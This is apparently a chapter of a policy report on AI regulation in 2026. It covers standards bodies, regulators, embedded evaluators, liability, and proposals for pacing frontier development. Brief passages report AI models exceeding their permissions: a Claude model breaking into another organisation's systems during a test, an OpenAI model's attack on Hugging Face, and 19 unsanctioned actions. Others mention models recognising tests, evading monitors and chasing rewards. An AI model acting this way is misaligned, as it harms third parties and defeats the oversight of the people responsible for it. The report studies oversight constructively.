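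## Who sets standards and checks that companies meet them?

A test can hold a developer back only if somebody else decides what counts as passing and can act on a failure. Consider a rule that developers should keep a complete record of what their AI agents do. If the rule is a voluntary standard, a company can ignore it without breaking the law. If it is a legal duty, the state can sue or fine a company that keeps no record. An outside auditor can report gaps in the record but usually can't punish anyone for them. If the company needs a licence, it can't run the agents until a regulator has approved its record-keeping.

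Licensing is the closest of these to a moratorium, because developers must wait for permission. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model. Sanders and Casar have proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue such licences.

### How a technical standard gains legal force

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how to assess risks and how to correct mistakes. An accredited auditor can certify that a company follows it, and a certificate normally lasts three years with annual checks. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The certificate covers a company's management and not its models, so it does not guarantee that the models will behave safely. A year after Anthropic was certified, a Claude model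 broke into another organisation's systems during a test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four activities (govern, map, measure and manage) but does not lead to a certificate. NIST added guidance on generative AI in 2024. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a revision that would drop references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

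Following either document is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, and a judge can treat it as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A Texas law in force since January 2026 also gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation and substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar framework.

The EU has a more formal method, which it has long used for products such as toys and lifts. For high-risk AI systems it works like this:

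1. The AI Act sets a general requirement, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.
2. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the requirement into detailed procedures.
3. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, write a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
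5. Regulators then presume that a company following this "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirement. A company may use another method but has to show that it works.

The committees drafting standards for the EU AI Act missed their April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The committees could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets an organisation set its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people outside the organisation. The missing standards were a main reason the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

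Even if these standards had arrived on time, they would have done little about frontier models, because they cover uses such as credit scoring. Engineers can agree on how to measure a credit model's errors, but they have no settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

### What regulators can demand

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. Those who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations generally have to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until a year later. For the largest models, the EU relies on a code of practice that it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while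 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But reporting duties start only when a company knows what happened, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a five-day deadline may give much less warning than it seems to.

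California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities.

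SB 53 improves on a voluntary framework by turning a company's published promises into legal duties. However, the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified on that ground.

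New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Illinois passed another transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026.

| Body | Demand information | Test a model | Fine a developer | Block a model |
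|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, and it can require access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California | Yes, through required reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, through required reports | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| US testing institute (CAISI) | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No |
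| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | No |

A company with $50 billion in annual sales could owe the EU a penalty of $1.5 billion. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or about ten minutes of sales.

Enforcement has barely started. No fines under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models seem to be public. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

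### Voluntary review in Washington and London

The US government checks new models mainly through a voluntary review, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. It gives officials up to 30 days to look for national security risks before a model is released. His administration had withdrawn an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Selected "trusted partners" may also get early access, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that they may have to disclose sensitive information in return.

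In early August the administration announced that the framework was finished but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part, according to another Fortune article (2026). The public can't judge what a successful review means without knowing at least what kinds of danger the reviewers looked for and how they decided. Some tests may still need to be secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them.

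According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the review may build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. The Biden administration began the unit's testing of AI models, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to tests before and after release, while Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated agreements from 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, depends on similar cooperation. It recorded the 19 unsanctioned actions described earlier, by Anthropic and OpenAI models, but could not have ordered either company to withdraw a model.

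On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up strong internal controls and a team to make sure they work, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have a board committee make sure any problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

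The accord is still a change of position. Officials had distrusted the groups best able to do such reviews, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters who want slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. A public promise can also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about what it does.

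### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had made a more ambitious promise on 12 September, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei said the evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

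As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over the publication of evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One idea under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluations harder to staff, because few people can do this work.

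Anthropic has since come fairly close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models themselves. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it cannot itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

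A lot depends on how narrow the redactions are. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The new terms might prevent that, but METR has not yet published a full report under them.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

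OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
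- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

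Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Screening evaluators for security risks is reasonable, but choosing which employees they may talk to is harder to justify, since the company may leave employees with bad news off the list.

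Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the main thing an auditor would do. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge and said it made problems easy to hide. They had a dispute with the company, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what access such work needs.

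OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Its terms on disclosure have already improved. During a trial in July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo can now publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it treats as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

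### The bill Anthropic circulated

Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can lose their access, so a law could give them a right to it. In June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Either a government agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government could run them. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

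The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

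Going to court has an advantage, because a judge would have demanded reasons for the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, which gave none. However, the government would have to show that harm is "imminent". Tests can show that a model is able to attack a power grid, but they rarely show that anyone is about to use it that way. The government would lose with evidence as unclear as Anthropic's biology tests.

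Without licensing, any firm can call itself an evaluator, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. Government inspection of the evaluators, which Amodei had included in June, would make this harder.

In November Amodei published five principles for legislation and moved closer to the critics on state laws. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agreed about frontier safety but thought federal law could reasonably override state law on more ordinary matters, such as child safety and the labelling of AI content.

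### Liability and insurance

Courts can put pressure on developers without anyone approving a model in advance. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to prevent that harm, including kinds that no regulator has thought of. The Los Angeles Times reported that California, in its suit against OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was careless.

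Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* the damage and *W* what the company is worth, its expected loss is

*p* × the smaller of *L* and *W*

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $20 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $20 billion a year, but the company's is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $1 billion a year on removing the danger. The company also couldn't be sued if the disaster killed everyone.

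Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, provided insurers offered enough cover. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will inspect its customers, as American boiler insurers have done since the 1860s, and charge more for bad practices. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. If the law required insurance and no insurer would sell it, development would stop, and private insurers would in effect decide who gets a licence.

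Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation and argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. This would also prevent companies from using compliance with a weak standard to avoid liability.

### Capture and expertise

Critics worry that large companies will control the regulators (regulatory capture). The June review gives them some evidence. Nolan (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited a draft of a framework that the public can't read, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

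Exemptions for small companies address one concern about regulatory capture, that large companies could use rules to keep out competitors. SB 53's main duties do not apply to a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, so the law is unlikely to be protecting Anthropic from a new competitor of that size. Exemptions do not address the risk that capture can also make rules too lenient. To reduce that risk, a regulator could choose each developer's auditor and fund the audits with an industry-wide levy, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing the company it examined.

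Amodei's preferred model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has a mixed record of overseeing companies. The agency lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work, partly because it has too few specialists. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators blamed failures at Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. But the FAA also grounded the aircraft for 20 months, against Boeing's commercial interests. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI models.

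The shortage of experts is at least as serious in AI. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, evaluates the leading developers, gives technical help to the EU AI Office, works with the UK institute and belongs to a NIST consortium. If METR overlooks a danger, several governments could overlook it too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its recent incidents, and six people each reading 200 a day would need about 1,100 years to read them all.

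Evaluators therefore use AI to read for them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. The agents' judgement should improve, but a regulator that used them would be relying on models made by the companies it regulates.

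Governments can also build their own expertise, as Britain has with its institute. An inspector does not need to know how to build a frontier model to notice that a company has switched off a monitor it promised to run. But judging whether the monitor would catch a model trying to evade it takes much rarer skills.

### Rules that stop at the border

The EU can make a developer withdraw a model from Europe, but the developer could keep using it in its American offices to design the next one.

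The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 was an attempt to agree on common practices across borders. The companies that signed promised outside testing when "appropriate", but each can decide when that is. Their promise to share alerts about serious incidents is more useful, since other developers may be able to fix the same fault before it causes harm. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

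Supporters of national rules can reply that a few countries matter far more than the rest. The Commerce Department's June order bound one American company but affected its customers everywhere. An American law would cover most frontier developers without a treaty, and a company that wants European customers has to meet European rules wherever it is based.

That reply is weaker for models that anyone can download. The best of these come from Chinese developers. Once a copy is on a user's computer, a regulator can fine the developer but can't recall the model.

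## Is slowing development easier to enforce than stopping it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals in the autumn of 2026 for pacing AI development, which means slowing it without halting it. Some of the proposed rules would delay the training of new models, and inspectors could check compliance much as they would for a halt. Others would restrict how a company uses a model it has already built, which is harder to check.

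### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei's first essay, in September, proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei thought voluntary standards would work better if permanent evaluators could verify them. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability.

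For the third step, Amodei described several levels of agreement, listed in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, or limit the speed of self-improvement. A broader slowdown or pause would be the hardest to achieve, and Amodei thought it unlikely soon because compliance is hard to verify and some country might cheat.

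His second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

1. A company assesses a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
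3. Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and a disclosure by his co-founder Sam McCandlish partly supports that choice. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶ operations, so it might miss some of these models. But Amodei's essay proposes no values for the capability thresholds, and they would be as hard to apply before training as the capability line in the Sanders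 and Casar bill.

### How the waiting period would work

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of the wait, which begins when training ends. A law would presumably start the wait at the same point. But developers save working copies of a model during training, and they could use one for research before the wait began. The law could prevent this by covering unfinished copies too.

A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISI, the US testing institute, could set the capability thresholds. That makes it an obvious candidate to decide on extensions too, though it would need new legal powers. Someone would also have to decide whether a new model is "much more capable" than the last, and a company could try to avoid the wait by building several models, each only slightly better than the one before.

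The company could keep using its older model for research during the wait, so the delay depends on how much better the new one is. Let *W* be the number of days the next model would take with the new model's help, *w* the length of the wait, and *s* the old model's research speed as a fraction of the new one's. As long as the old model can't finish the job during the wait,

time to the next model = *W* + *w* × (1 − *s*)

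Here are two invented cases:

| Old model's speed | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the new model's | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| One-tenth of the new model's | 10 days | 23 days | 91 days |

In the first case, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference, and a 90-day wait slows development by a quarter. In the second, AI is improving itself so quickly that a new generation could arrive every 10 days, and a 90-day wait stretches that to three months. The rule would therefore slow runaway self-improvement much more than ordinary progress, though even a short wait gives people some time to study a model before it starts work on its successor.

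A company that secretly ignored the 90-day wait would also gain more time in the second case, 81 days instead of 30. The penalty or the chance of detection would therefore have to rise as AI got better at research.

Breaking the rule would produce no new product and perhaps no unusual use of electricity. The evidence would be in the company's own records of who used the new model and for what. Evaluators with employee-like access could read those records, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

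### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. The company has also put off pretraining its next model. It had planned to begin in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and longer if its safety and security are not good enough by then.

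Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin. The post still believes the date moved, because Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes a company's word more reliable, but the disclosure shows only that a delay happened. Anthropic still decides when its safety work is good enough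 to end the delay.

The 14-day rule is harder to check. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of how the new model was used. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's best model also improved despite the delay. The company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and 机器之心 reports that an internal model from later that month scored well above it. Anthropic had postponed one large training run but continued smaller research.

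### OpenAI's limits

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The post gives no numbers or penalties and doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

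Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Suppose the text has two tokens. One model gives the first correct token a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is

1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

This model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

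OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The loss on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

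Perplexity has advantages for enforcement. Developers can forecast a model's perplexity before training and measure it during the run, so an inspector could order a stop before the model crossed the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute limit misses. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for that reason.

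But a model's next-token prediction score can't show when the model has become too capable for people to understand, because language models have been better than humans at this task for years.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, so it misses everything the model later learns from reinforcement learning.

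IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit on loss alone could have missed several years of progress. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but enforcement would then depend largely on those evaluations.

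Developers could also manipulate the score. Suppose a test passage contains 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.76 per token, or 760 in total. If the developer used longer tokens, so that the same passage had only 850, an equally good model would have a loss of about 0.89 per token. A regulator could prevent this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. A developer could also change the mixture of training data to make its score look worse, which would be harder to deal with. Kaplan warned about this kind of manipulation too, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

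Finally, a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this risky because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related objection from Anthropic's reply, which is that developers could spend the time finding better training methods and might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

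Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evaluators inside companies. These capture more of the danger than loss does, but most work only once a model exists.

A failed test could also trigger a pause at several companies at once. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work too. The company that found the danger would then be less likely to fall behind for admitting it, though it would still have to trust the others to pause.

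### Do partial rules win more consent?

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also stress that slower progress could mean losing benefits, including new cures for diseases. They recommend that the United States prepare now for pacing, with policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

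Pacing keeps more of these benefits than a halt does. During Amodei's waiting period, for example, a hospital could in principle use the new model before its developer was allowed to use it for AI research. But rival developers might also be customers, and if the law restricted only the company that built the model, they could use it to improve their own. The law would need to cover every frontier developer, and somebody would have to check how customers used the model.

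The evidence that companies and governments would agree to a slowdown is mixed. Amodei's main rivals backed his September proposal, but governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Supporters of a ban were not satisfied either. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by renewing his call to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

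The companies have agreed mainly to the general idea. Accepting a binding rule that requires a real sacrifice would be a better test of their support. So far, Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause have both left the companies in control of when to restart.

China's agreement may matter less for a slowdown than for a long halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited compute or automated research. In Gan's model, too, the follower slows down when the leader does. This effect makes a modest American rule more practical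 without a treaty, though the lead would still shrink if the rule lasted long enough.

Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause by one side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about verification.

### Is a full stop simpler to verify?

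Supporters of a full stop can argue that it spares inspectors from deciding which advanced work is allowed. Suppose that during the 60-to-90-day wait, a safety team uses a new model to write training exercises that reward honest answers, and another team in the same building wants to use it to write exercises that reward good programming. The first team's work is exempt and the second team's is forbidden, but both would run the same model on the same chips, with similar network traffic and power use. An inspector would have to read the exercises to tell them apart, and an exercise that rewards honest reporting of software bugs might serve both purposes.

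Evaluators would have a lot to read. Suppose the company runs 100,000 AI research jobs a day and 1% of them break the rule. An automated monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted jobs would flag 900 forbidden jobs and 4,950 permitted ones each day. Six evaluators who each checked 200 a day would cover about a fifth of the flagged jobs, including roughly 185 forbidden ones. That is plenty to expose systematic cheating if the records are complete and the evaluators can recognise a breach. The bigger problem is that the company could defend many of those 185 jobs as safety research.

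A strict enough stop is simpler to verify than a slowdown. If nobody could use the new model at all, evaluators would only have to confirm that no computer was running it. If every AI chip had to be off, they could check the power supply. But stops this strict would also prevent useful safety work or switch off products that people rely on. Most proposals for a halt are less strict. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would still have to work out whether anyone was using those models for forbidden research.

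Companies could reduce the need for judgement by restricting who can use a new model instead of what they may do with it. The model could stay on a separate cluster, with accounts only for safety staff and evaluators. Checking a list of accounts would be much easier for an evaluator than checking the purpose of every job. The safety staff might still discover something that helped the company build a more capable model. Anthropic has begun requiring tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

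Inspectors would not have to draw these distinctions to enforce a delay to a large training run. The delay is a short moratorium on one activity, and they could check it with the same chip monitoring that a longer halt would need. This complicates Amodei's view that a limit on self-improvement would be easier to achieve internationally than a broad pause. Governments may find the limit easier to accept because it allows more work to continue, but it may be harder to check. A large training run needs many chips working together for months, while a forbidden research job may leave no evidence outside records held by the suspected country.

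### Comparing the alternatives

The scores below are judgements about each instrument as applied to frontier AI in December 2026. "Moratorium" here means a halt on training above a compute threshold, and "pacing" includes delayed training runs and waiting periods.

| Instrument | A line that can be applied | Early detection | Power to stop the work | Penalty larger than the gain | Cover over everyone |
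|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | **Good.** Developers can count operations in advance, but the limit must keep falling. | **Mixed.** Large runs are visible, but small or scattered ones may not be. | **Weak.** The United States would need a new law. | **Mixed.** Proposed penalties are severe, but cheating could bring a decisive lead. | **Weak.** A long halt needs at least the United States and China. |
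| Impact assessment | **Mixed.** A missing study is obvious, but a poor one is a matter of opinion. | **Mixed.** The study comes early but may not foresee the harm. | **Weak.** The organisation can usually proceed whatever it finds. | **Good.** Compliance is cheap, so a modest fine could be enough. | **Mixed.** One country can require it alone, but its rule stops at the border. |
| Testing | **Mixed.** Some skills have clear tests, but many results are ambiguous. | **Weak.** Most tests come after training, and models may recognise them. | **Weak.** The developer usually makes the decision. | **Weak.** A company can rewrite its own rules at little cost. | **Mixed.** Leading developers test their models, but to different standards. |
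| Licensing | **Mixed.** Compute can show who needs a licence, but not who deserves one. | **Mixed.** Applicants reveal their plans, but inspectors must find anyone who doesn't apply. | **Good.** A regulator could refuse permission, once a law created one. | **Mixed.** Losing a licence is costly, but a secret run might be worth the risk. | **Weak.** Foreign developers can carry on outside the country's market. |
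| Pacing | **Mixed.** A start date is clear, but "safety work" is not. | **Mixed.** Inspectors can see an early training run more easily than forbidden use of a model. | **Weak.** Companies currently set and end their own delays. | **Mixed.** A short wait offers less to gain from cheating, but that gain grows as AI improves. | **Mixed.** The United States could probably slow down alone for a while, but not indefinitely. |
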